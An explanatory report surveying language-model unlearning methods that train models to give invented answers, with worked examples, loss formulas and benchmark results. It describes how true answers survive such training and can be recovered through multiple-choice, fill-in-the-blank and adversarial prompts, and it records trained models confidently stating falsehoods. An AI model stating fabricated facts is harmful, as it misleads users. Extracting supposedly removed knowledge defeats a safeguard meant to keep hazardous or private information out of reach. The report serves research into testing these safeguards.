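# Vulnerability of unlearning methods that make language models fabricate answers

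## What unlearning is and how methods change a model's answers

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain content. In a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, that content may be a private person's biography, a novel, or knowledge useful for building a weapon. Developers usually unlearn content by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a finished model. Some methods only make the unwanted text less probable, some train the model to decline to answer, and some train it to give false answers. Methods of the last kind often pass ordinary tests, but researchers have recovered true answers from the resulting models, which can also give false answers on subjects that nobody meant to change.

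### Why not simply retrain?

The first pressure to unlearn came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the erasure of their personal data (*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2024), and a model that can recite someone's life story arguably holds such data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would prefer that a chatbot not answer questions about them. Copyright is another motive. *Who's Harry Potter* (Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, 2023), one of the earliest attempts at unlearning in a language model, tried to remove J. K. Rowling's books.

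The third is hazardous knowledge. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get round a refusal with crafted prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is safer because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks, though this holds only if unlearning has actually removed the knowledge.

Deleting the unwanted data and retraining from scratch would solve the problem, but it requires a great deal of computation. Training Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, took about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A single chip would need nearly two centuries, and every new erasure request would require another run. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead made the much smaller 7-billion-parameter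 Llama 2 unlearn people in under ten minutes on average, using two chips. An older method, SISA training, reduces retraining by splitting the data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only on the affected shard. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) argues that even this partial retraining takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

Finding the relevant training data is another obstacle besides money, because a model may have picked up one fact from many documents. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. Outsiders mostly cannot search at all, because few developers publish their training data.

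### The standard of success

The *forget set* is the data whose content the model should lose, and the *retain set* is the data on which its behaviour should stay the same. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from the start without the forget set. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) defines unlearning as exact when the unlearned model's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of the reference.

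Approximate methods promise less. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write their common form as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The first term penalises the model for still showing the forgotten content, the second penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and λ sets how much the second counts against the first. In principle the retain set is all the remaining training data. In practice, as Jin and colleagues point out, it is a very small sample of it, and a badly chosen sample can harm the model.

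Since nobody retrains a large commercial model merely to have something to compare against, the usual benchmarks have had to find ways round the missing reference:

- TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, has 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, which researchers first teach to a model and then partly remove.
- WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), from Liu and colleagues, covers 100 real but little-known people, with 476 questions about them and 1,826 about other subjects linked from their Wikipedia pages.
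- RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), from Jin and colleagues, asks for the removal of 200 famous people and tests it with 13,131 probes, without supplying any forget or retain text.
- WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security; Li and colleagues count 4,157 of them, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset.

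All four benchmarks are still in use. *ICCU* (2026) uses TOFU and WMDP, and *RepSelect* (2026) uses RWKU. TOFU is the only one for which retraining a reference model takes little compute, because its fictional authors appear only in a small fine-tuning set. For the other three, researchers have to use a model's answers to infer what it has lost.

### One fact, several kinds of answer

Wilhelm Wattenbach was a German historian, born in 1819 in Rantzau, a village in Holstein. He is one of the people in WPU, which excludes celebrities because facts about them are too entangled with the rest of what a model has learned. Suppose a developer must remove his birthplace from a model. Asked where Wattenbach was born, the original model answers "Rantzau", but after unlearning, its answer depends on the method used.

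A *suppression method* only lowers the probability of the forgotten content. It minimises log p(x), where x is a passage about Wattenbach and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. The objective doesn't specify what should become more probable instead, so the model might name another town, change the subject or break down. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour when they asked unlearned models about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet. After gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, the model produced a string of Vs. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), a milder version with a bounded penalty, it began to talk about Pope Benedict XVI.

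A *fabrication method* trains the model to replace the true answer with an invented one. It minimises −log p(ã | q), which raises the probability of the invented answer ã to the question q, and the model then answers "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin". *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this counterfactual tuning. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) calls it obfuscation and classes it as adding knowledge rather than removing any. The method in *Who's Harry Potter* is also a fabrication method, and it takes its false answers from what the model would write about somebody else. With the version that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, the model described Varchi as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer who lived from 1684 to 1743.

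A *refusal method* has the same form of objective but replaces the invented answer with a statement of ignorance, such as "I have no information about Wilhelm Wattenbach".

Representation methods disturb the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer, without specifying a new answer. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced under the name CUT. It pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a random vector and keeps those for other text near their original values.

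Researchers disagree on how to classify unlearning methods. Sun and colleagues treat NPO as an early form of obfuscation, whereas Ye and colleagues class it as suppression. Suppression fits the loss function better, because the NPO loss penalises the answer to be forgotten and contains no false answer. Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families, none of which covers fabrication.

The way a model is trained also doesn't guarantee what kind of answer it will give. Liu and colleagues trained a model toward an average of what the original model would write about twenty other people, all of which was false of the person being asked about, and the model mostly replied that it had no information. They trained another model mainly on "I don't know" replies, and it described Varchi as a 17th-century physician and alchemist. The family names describe only what a method trains toward,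 so the answers need to be checked separately.

### Four meanings of "target"

These papers use the word "target" in different senses. For Liu and colleagues and for Jin and colleagues, the "unlearning target" is the person the model should forget. Ye and colleagues also use "target" in that sense, but their "false targets" are the outputs that training aims at. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) likewise calls the random vector in RMU a target. Sun and colleagues use "target level" of uncertainty to mean the uncertainty of an ideal model that never saw the fact. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) uses "target model" for the model before any unlearning.

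To avoid confusion, this report uses separate names for these things. Wattenbach is the *forgotten subject*, and his birth in Rantzau is the *forgotten fact*. The *training target* is the output that a method trains the model to give instead, which may be "Berlin", a refusal, or an even spread of probability over several options. The ideal is called the *retrained reference*, and the model before unlearning is called the *original model*.

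### Two ways to fail

An unlearned model can fail because someone recovers the true answer from it or because it states falsehoods. Liu and colleagues address these failures separately in their criteria for good unlearning. A model should not release the facts under a jailbreak, and it should admit ignorance rather than fabricate. Methods that make models fabricate answers are vulnerable to both failures, and asking the question directly, the most natural test, can miss both.

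A multiple-choice question can recover a true answer that unlearning has hidden, because a direct question normally brings out only the answer the model ranks highest. Suppose that after unlearning, a model gives the false answer "Berlin" a probability of 0.5 and the true answer "Rantzau" 0.3, with the rest spread over other places. It answers a direct question with "Berlin", so the unlearning appears to have worked. But if it has to choose among Vienna, Rantzau and Geneva, it picks Rantzau, because "Berlin" is not an option.

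Direct questions made forgetting look more complete than it was when Sun and colleagues applied an improved form of the *Who's Harry Potter* method to people from WPU. On these questions, a score for word overlap with the true answer fell from 53 to 21 out of 100. On multiple-choice questions with five options, the same model still chose the correct answer 37% of the time, which is half the original model's 74% but well above the 20% expected from blind guessing. Some of the excess may come from informed guessing, since a model can guess a German birthplace from a German name without knowing anything else about the person, but it is hard to say how much without a retrained reference. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern across several kinds of method. Fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts drew out knowledge that had seemed to be gone when they asked ordinary questions.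 Maini and colleagues had already warned that a method might change a model's output only for prompts close to one particular wording.

False details escape notice for a different reason. Most measures of forgetting reward answers for being far from the truth, and an invented answer is as far from it as a refusal. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade how well each answer protected the forgotten person, and their instructions allow full marks for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. They count refusals separately to catch invented answers. When Sun and colleagues asked a model what position Wattenbach held at Berlin, it replied that he was Chancellor of Germany, although he was a professor of history. That reply could get full marks if it were graded only on how well it protects the secret.

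The same model also placed Rantzau in the state of New York. A test with questions only about Wattenbach misses this error, because the error is about a village whose details the model was supposed to retain. Ye and colleagues found an even wider effect, in which fabrication methods raised the rate of invented answers to general questions unrelated to the forgotten people.

Inventing facts about Wattenbach himself may not be a failure if the goal is to match the retrained reference. A model that had never read about him could well guess at a birthplace, and a faithful copy of that model should guess too. Some evidence supports this view. On TOFU, Liu and colleagues came closer to the retrained reference when they trained toward one borrowed identity than when they averaged over many, although averaging reduced fabrication on WPU. Matching the reference can therefore conflict with being honest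 about ignorance, and a developer may have to choose between them. For a real person who asked for erasure, a confident falsehood in place of the truth is a doubtful gain. The misplaced village is still a failure, because the retrained reference would have had no reason to change its location.

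## How a model is trained to give fabricated answers

A fabrication method needs a supply of false answers and a loss that makes the model prefer them. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced the earliest such method, which was meant to imitate a model that had never read J. K. Rowling's novels rather than to produce falsehoods. Such a model would still answer questions about Harry Potter, but it would make up the answers, so the training targets were made up too. Later researchers also used substitute answers but produced them in other ways, and some also trained the model directly against the true answer.

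### The Harry Potter method, step by step

Eldan and Russinovich rejected the obvious way to unlearn a text, gradient ascent (reversed training), for two reasons. First, most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text has Harry introduce himself, reversed training mainly damages the model's ability to handle the phrase "my name is". Second, even where the text does depend on the plot, reversed training can make another answer from the same books more likely. In a sentence about Harry's best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" raises the probability of "Hermione".

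They looked instead for what they call the generic prediction, the token that a model not trained on the books would predict at each position. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the estimates.

The first estimate starts by making the problem worse. They trained the original model, the chat version of Llama 2 7B, further on 2.1 million tokens of the novels and a million tokens of synthetic discussion about them. The resulting *reinforced model* completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt points to Harry Potter. They then compared the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. A token whose score rose during the extra training probably owes its place to the books, so they marked it down:

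$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here v_baseline holds the original model's logits, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and α, set to 5, controls the size of the penalty.

Made-up logits for the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau, illustrate the formula. Suppose that after the words "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", the original model gives Rantzau a logit of 10, Berlin 8 and Vienna 7. Further training on his biography changes these to 11, 8 and 6.5. Rantzau's logit has risen by 1, so its generic score is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, while Berlin keeps its 8 and becomes the prediction. Without the ReLU, Vienna would gain 2.5 points because its logit fell, and it would become the prediction with 9.5, even though both models score it below Berlin.

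The formula fails when the original model is already sure of the answer. If extra training raises Rantzau's score only from 10 to 10.2, the penalty is 1 and Rantzau still ranks first with 9. The formula can also fail when two possible answers come from the same source. If the original model ranks Ron above Hermione and the reinforced model reverses the order, the formula penalises Hermione and Ron stays ahead.

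The other estimate avoids this problem by hiding the subject's identity. Eldan and Russinovich gave passages from the books to GPT-4 and had it list distinctive expressions with a neutral replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They collected about 1,500 such pairs, rewrote the books with the replacements, and recorded what the original model predicted at each position. With "Harry" replaced by "Jon", the model has no cue to continue "Jon studies" with "magic".

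Replacing names can make the training text contradict itself. If Harry walks up to someone and says "my name is Harry", the model learns from the rewritten text that a character called Harry introduces himself as Jon. To limit such contradictions, the method leaves repeated appearances of a replaced name out of the loss and lowers the scores of replacements that have already occurred in the same block of text.

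In the combined procedure, the baseline logits in the formula are computed on the rewritten text, and the reinforced model's logits on the original text. Eldan and Russinovich kept only the highest-scoring token at each position, then fine-tuned the original model on the real books with these tokens as the labels, or correct next words. In one passage, the label is "her" where the book has "Ron", "Jack" where it has "Harry", and "gaze" where it has "wands". For Wattenbach, the original model would be given "Paul Marston was born in" and might rank "Berlin" first. "Berlin" would then become the label after "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", so the false birthplace would be the model's guess for an unfamiliar name.

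Fine-tuning took about 150 steps, or half an hour on four A100 chips. GPT-4 graded the model's completions of 300 prompts to measure its familiarity with Harry Potter. The resulting score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 within 20 steps and to 0.007 by step 80. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. Scores on general benchmarks dropped slightly. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the score fell from 0.577 to 0.557.

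When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director whose best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Some of the original content remained in altered form. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that cleverer prompts might extract more of the original content, and they released the model for others to try.

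Both estimates mattered, though unequally. The reinforced model alone was not enough to remove even the names of Harry's best friends. Name replacement alone reached the same familiarity score as both together, but it reduced general ability more, with the HellaSwag score falling to 0.54.

### Borrowing another person's life

Liu and colleagues kept the replacement of names, dropped the reinforced model, and changed what the new model learns from. Their version with a single replacement name, which they call WHP+, works as follows on a sentence from Wattenbach's Wikipedia page:

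1. Take the text so far, "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", and change the name to Paul Marston.
2. Add an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible next token. The original model acts here as the *teacher*.
3. Wherever the teacher gives probability to Marston's name, move that probability back to Wattenbach's.
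4. Train a copy of the model, the *student*, to give the same probabilities when it reads the sentence with Wattenbach's name in it.

For the last step they minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

at every position in the page, where p̂ is the teacher's distribution after the names are back in place, p_θ′ is the student's, and the KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Eldan and Russinovich had trained on one token per position, whereas this student also learns how the teacher divides its probability among the alternatives. Restoring the name matters because students trained without that step tended to change the subject halfway through an answer and carry on about someone else.

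Only the name changes, so the teacher can still use the rest of the page. If a later sentence is about the village of Rantzau itself, the teacher continues it with the original model's information about the place. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Liu and colleagues also replaced book titles, but with titles of similar meaning. "Shale Stories" might become "Slate Tales", since a reader can tell from the title alone that the book relates to rock.

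They justify the procedure with a causal argument. The facts of Wattenbach's life, E, influence both the text X that people write about him and the next word Y. To cut out that influence, one would average over lives he might have had:

$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The original model knows only one life for Wattenbach, so the method uses other people's lives as the alternatives. WHP+ uses a single term of the sum, so the student learns one specific false biography. Averaging over twenty names spreads out the probabilities until no town is much more likely than the rest, and phrases such as "I don't know" can become the most likely answers. That explains why the averaged version declined to answer over 90% of WPU's questions about the forgotten people.

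The name WHP+ covers two procedures. In the one Sun and colleagues describe, a teacher writes new passages about unrelated people, whose names are then replaced with that of the person to be forgotten. The student is therefore trained on an invented biography, while in the standard version by Liu and colleagues it is trained on Wattenbach's real page. This difference may affect what other errors the model makes, so results for one version may not carry over to the other. The model that wrongly placed the village of Rantzau in New York was trained with the passage-writing procedure, and Sun and colleagues trace the error to a training passage in which the United States had replaced Germany.

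### Training directly on false statements

A developer can also skip the teacher, write the falsehood down and fine-tune on it. In the question-and-answer form, the model sees "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" and learns to reply "Berlin", with the loss −log p(ã | q) given earlier. Ye and colleagues also describe a passage form, in which the model trains on a false biography x̃ in the same way that it first learned to predict text:

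$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(\tilde x_t \mid \tilde x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token in the passage. For "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin and studied history", most of the terms concern ordinary grammar, and only the term for "Berlin" concerns his birthplace. Passages written independently may also give different birthplaces, and Ye and colleagues link such inconsistencies to damage to unrelated knowledge.

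Neither form includes Rantzau. Because probabilities add up to one, raising Berlin's probability must lower that of something else, but the loss is just as low whether Rantzau retains most of the remaining probability or none of it.

Preference training brings the true answer into the loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers normally use to make a model favour the replies that people like, takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. For unlearning, the preferred answer can be the false one, ã, and the rejected answer the true one, y:

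$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde a \mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}\right)$$

π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the original model. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. With Berlin as ã and Rantzau as y, the loss falls when Berlin's probability rises relative to Rantzau's. This can happen even if both become less probable, as long as Rantzau's probability falls by a larger factor.

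Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, built AltPO on this loss. DPO already trains the model away from the true answer, so AltPO's contribution is mostly the false answers. They show the original model a question with its true answer and instruct it to write a plausible alternative with different facts. They repeat this five times per question. They also add a retain term for other subjects. For Wattenbach, the five alternatives might be Berlin, Vienna, Kiel, Dresden and Munich, each paired with the true answer, Rantzau.

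They use several alternative answers because a model trained on only one tends to repeat it confidently. When a model had to forget a tenth of TOFU's authors, the average probability it gave its own answers fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. The retrained reference scored 0.89, so with five alternatives the model was less confident in its fabricated answers than a model that had never learned the facts was in its guesses.

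Mekala and colleagues showed how much the pressure against the true answer matters by removing parts of the method. They used TOFU's *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the probabilities the unlearned model and the retrained reference assign to true answers relative to false ones. When the p-value is above 0.05, the test cannot reliably distinguish the two models.

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality |
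|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| False answers only, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| False answers only, DPO-style loss | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| False answers, plus gradient ascent on the true one | 0.14 |
| AltPO | 0.74 |

By this measure, training on five false answers per question had almost no effect unless the loss also lowered the probability of the true answer. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable because these p-values vary a good deal. For example, AltPO scored 0.06 with one false answer per question, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten.

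If the original model writes the alternatives and follows instructions badly, it may include the true answer in them. Mekala and colleagues therefore also generated alternatives with a base version of Llama 2 that had not been trained on the TOFU authors, and reached a similar forget quality of 0.71.

### Invention without a false training target

Take the false answer out of the DPO loss, and what remains is negative preference optimisation, or NPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it in this way as a replacement for gradient ascent. For a question q and its true answer y, the two losses, each averaged over the forget set, are

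$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$$

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Training minimises both. The gradient ascent loss has no floor, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The model can go on lowering the loss long after "Rantzau" has disappeared from its answers, and every further step disturbs weights that it needs for other things. The NPO loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

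$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the true answer becomes less probable. When the probability of "Rantzau" has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, W is about 0.02 for β = 1, and training on that question has nearly stopped. For β = 0.1, W is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression, a simplified setting, that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

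Under either loss, lowering the probability of "Rantzau" raises the total probability of the other candidates. If training lowers only Rantzau's logit, the others share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. For example, if Rantzau starts at 0.80, Berlin at 0.10, Kiel at 0.06 and the opening word of a refusal at 0.04, then cutting Rantzau to 0.02 raises Berlin to 0.49, Kiel to 0.29 and the refusal to 0.20. The model's most likely answer is now that Wattenbach was born in Berlin, although nobody trained it to give that answer. The jump from Ron to Hermione that worried Eldan and Russinovich is the same effect.

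Real training also changes the other logits, because the same weights serve many purposes. Gradient ascent often shifts probability to tokens that make no sense. A retain term counteracts this. When Zhang and colleagues added one to NPO, the model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences that followed the usual pattern but contained false content. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact, so some other name takes its place. Consistent with this, forget quality rose as they increased the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2, although it fell when they increased the weight further to 5.

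How often NPO produces fluent fabricated answers is disputed. Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers about authors the model was trained to forget were sensible and consistent with the question. They report two scores for NPO with a retain term on the same task, 0.20 and 0.52, without explaining the difference. Both are well below AltPO's 0.86. Many of the NPO answers were nonsense or contradicted the question, for example by changing the author's name.

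Some developers filled the gap with false content without trying to make it plausible. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, a method that others usually call LLMU, combined three losses:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

The loss L_fgt applies gradient ascent to the unwanted answers, and L_nor keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original. L_rdn trains the model to answer each forget-set question with replies to unrelated questions. For example, it might train the model to answer "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" with a sentence about the population of China. The ε values set the weight of each loss.

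Yao and colleagues added these mismatched answers partly because the loss during gradient ascent was a misleading measure of progress. When they tried to remove harmful replies from a small model, OPT-1.3B, the loss on those replies rose above 60 within about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful replies. One likely reason is that the probability removed from those replies had shifted to other harmful wordings. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered some of the same questions with only blank space.

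Training on mismatched but grammatical sentences was supposed to keep the model's language intact, but the results were uneven. The share of distinct tokens in answers to harmful questions rose from 0.12 to 0.83 for OPT-1.3B but fell from 0.95 to 0.24 for Llama 2 7B. Answers to ordinary questions scored better for all three models tested. When the task was to forget the first Harry Potter book, however, the models mostly repeated a single character, whether or not their training included the mismatched answers.

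### The case for fabricated answers

The most common argument for fabrication is fluency, because fabrication gives the model something definite and readable to say, while suppression does not. Mekala and colleagues add a privacy argument. A model that breaks down only when someone mentions Wattenbach shows that its developer removed something about him, and this may help an attacker work out whether his biography was in the training data. They ran a statistical test on how much gibberish the models produced about the forgotten authors. The test distinguished NPO from the retrained reference (p ≈ 10⁻¹³) but did not distinguish AltPO from it (p = 0.92).

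Advocates also claim that fabrication makes training more stable. Mekala and colleagues argue that "Berlin" is close to what the model would have said anyway, so learning it should require smaller changes to the weights than learning one stock refusal for every question. Their evidence is indirect. AltPO's scores changed more smoothly during training than those of the same loss with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Sun and colleagues criticize these methods, but they also attribute the methods' popularity to stability and to how little they harm other knowledge. Ye and colleagues, however, later measured considerable harm.

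Training a model to answer "I don't know" about some people can make it answer that way about everything, a known side effect of refusal training that fabrication seemed to avoid. Zhang and colleagues saw refusal-trained models give such answers even to common-sense questions. On the smallest TOFU task, in which the model forgets 1% of the authors, the refusal version of the preference loss lowered general performance from 0.62 to 0.52, while AltPO left it at 0.62.

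Yao and colleagues objected to fabricated answers in 2023, arguing that a model which calls Harry Potter an actor misinforms its users and that no answer is better than a wrong one. Mekala and colleagues do not take a side on whether a model should guess or admit ignorance, but they suggest filtering out low-confidence answers to limit misinformation. Such a filter acts on the model's output and does not change its weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

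## Why the true answer can survive under fabricated ones

A model that has learned to say Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin may still have the true association with Rantzau. Sun and colleagues base a general argument against fabrication methods on this. They represent a model's knowledge as a graph in which a relation such as "born in" links a subject, Wattenbach, to an object, Rantzau. They define unlearning as deleting that link. Fabrication adds links from Wattenbach to Berlin, Vienna or Kiel but leaves the original in place, so a question that rules out the new places can still elicit Rantzau.

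### The entropy argument

Nobody can look up such a link in a model's weights, so Sun and colleagues restated the argument in terms of uncertainty, which they measure by entropy. For a subject X, a relation R and possible answers y,

$$H(Y \mid X, R) = -\sum_y P(y \mid X, R)\,\ln P(y \mid X, R)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n possible answers are equally probable.

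Genuine unlearning has to meet two conditions. The unlearned model should be about as uncertain as the retrained reference, and its most probable response should be a refusal, since a well-behaved chat model admits it when it lacks an answer:

$$H_{\text{unlearned}}(Y \mid X, R) \approx H_{\text{reference}}(Y \mid X, R)$$

$$\arg\max_a P_{\text{unlearned}}(a \mid X, R) = \text{refusal}$$

Sun and colleagues expect fabrication to fail both. It moves probability from the true answer to a limited number of false ones, so the model's uncertainty stays too low:

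$$H_{\text{fabricating}}(Y \mid X, R) < H_{\text{reference}}(Y \mid X, R)$$

A made-up example shows how the true answer could then come back. Suppose that after training, the model gives Berlin, Vienna and Kiel a probability of 0.30 each as Wattenbach's birthplace, the true answer Rantzau 0.06, and four other towns 0.01 each. The entropy is about 1.44, compared with 3.00 for a model that gave twenty towns equal probability. If asked an open question about the birthplace, the model would usually name one of the three false towns. Now suppose a question offers only Rantzau and three of the 0.01 towns, Geneva, Dresden and Munich, which never appeared in the training. Rantzau's share of the probability is then 0.06/0.09, or 67%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

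This calculation assumes that the answers have the same relative probabilities in the multiple-choice question as in the open one. They may not, because the model reads a different text and answers with a letter instead of a town, and fine-tuning may have changed its behaviour more on one kind of question than on the other. The true answer's probability could therefore be higher or lower than 67%.

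Entropy is also an imperfect guide to whether the fact has survived, because it doesn't depend on which answers have the probability. If the three false towns keep 0.30 each and Rantzau is one of ten towns with 0.01 each, the entropy is still low, at 1.54, but the same four-option question gives Rantzau only 25%. Conversely, if Rantzau has 0.02 and 98 other towns have 0.01 each, the entropy is 4.59, yet Rantzau gets 40% of the probability in a question with three of those towns. Recovery depends on how probable the true answer is compared with false answers that nobody trained the model to give.

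The inequality also depends on how uncertain a model is about things it never learned. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) compared a model's predictions for 50 real facts with its predictions for 50 invented ones, which it could not have learned. At the tokens that carry the answer, average entropy was 1.42 for the real facts and 3.96 for the invented ones. This supports the premise that a model is uncertain about facts it never learned, although testing on invented facts is only a stand-in for testing a model retrained without the real ones. The model's top prediction for an invented fact still had an average probability of 0.25, so its predictions were not spread evenly.

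The inequality may often hold, but not always. On TOFU, AltPO left the model less confident in its answers than the retrained reference was.

### The test on ten people

Sun and colleagues tested the argument on ten people from WPU, a benchmark of little-known people with Wikipedia pages. They divided them into five pairs, unlearned one pair at a time, and averaged the results. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the open questions on Qwen 2.5 7B. For fabrication, they used the version of WHP+ that trains on invented biographies. They also tried NPO, a suppression method, but left it out of the later tests because it lowered the score from 91 to 77 for people the model should have remembered. Those tests therefore compare fabrication only with the unmodified model and a method of their own, not with suppression.

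Their own method, DF-MCQ, flattens the model's distribution over the options of multiple-choice questions. The model first writes 20 passages about the person, from which a language model generates 300 to 400 questions with options. Nobody needs to know the correct answers, because training only makes the option letters equally probable:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c \mid X_i)\;\|\;U(c)\big)$$

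Here X_i is a question, c an option letter and U the even distribution. With C options, each term equals ln C minus the entropy of the model's choice, so minimising the loss maximises uncertainty. In the four-option example above, where Rantzau has 67%, the loss is 0.38, and it reaches zero when every town has 25%. A second term covers questions about 100 celebrities and keeps the model's choices close to the original's:

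$$L_{\text{retain}} = \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c \mid X_j)\;\|\;P_{\text{original}}(c \mid X_j)\big)$$

Without it, the model could learn to spread its probability evenly on every multiple-choice question, whoever the question is about. Training minimises the sum of the two losses and takes 15 minutes per pair on one A100 chip.

On open questions about the forgotten people, the DF-MCQ model refused to answer 92.72% of the time and the WHP+ model 9.23%, while the original model never refused. On Qwen, the rates were 88.17% for DF-MCQ and 12.26% for WHP+. The high DF-MCQ rates are striking because the training questions contain no refusals. However, after each round of training, Sun and colleagues asked the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate so that the model would reply that it had no information. The refusal rate therefore partly reflects this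 tuning.

They then used two kinds of closed question. Each yes-no question contained one possible answer, such as "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Geneva?" Each multiple-choice question had five options: the true answer, one false answer from the fabricated training passages, and three other false answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with entropy in brackets. The maximum entropy is 0.69 for yes-no questions and 1.61 for multiple-choice questions.

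| Questions | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no, true answer proposed (23) | 100.0 (0.09) | 100.0 (0.43) | 77.60 (0.65) |
| Yes-no, false answer from the fabricated passages (291) | 69.56 (0.29) | 0.0 (0.46) | 41.90 (0.66) |
| Yes-no, other false answer (231) | 52.28 (0.26) | 0.0 (0.48) | 34.46 (0.64) |
| Multiple choice, forgotten people (238) | 74.26 (0.18) | 36.73 (1.10) | 18.86 (1.61) |
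| Multiple choice, related subjects (364) | 76.73 (0.20) | 73.08 (0.55) | 63.19 (0.66) |

WHP+ scored 100% in the top row because it answered "yes" to every question about the forgotten people, including all 522 with false answers. Its replies therefore carried no information about which answers were true, and the score doesn't prove that the true answers survived. Sun and colleagues found that this tendency grew stronger with more fabricated passages and with higher learning rates. Across those settings, the rate of "yes" answers correlated at 0.84 with how far the model's open answers had moved from the truth. The entropy of WHP+'s answers was slightly lower, meaning the model was more certain of its "yes", when the proposed answer was true (0.43, against 0.46 and 0.48), but this difference means little with only 23 true questions.

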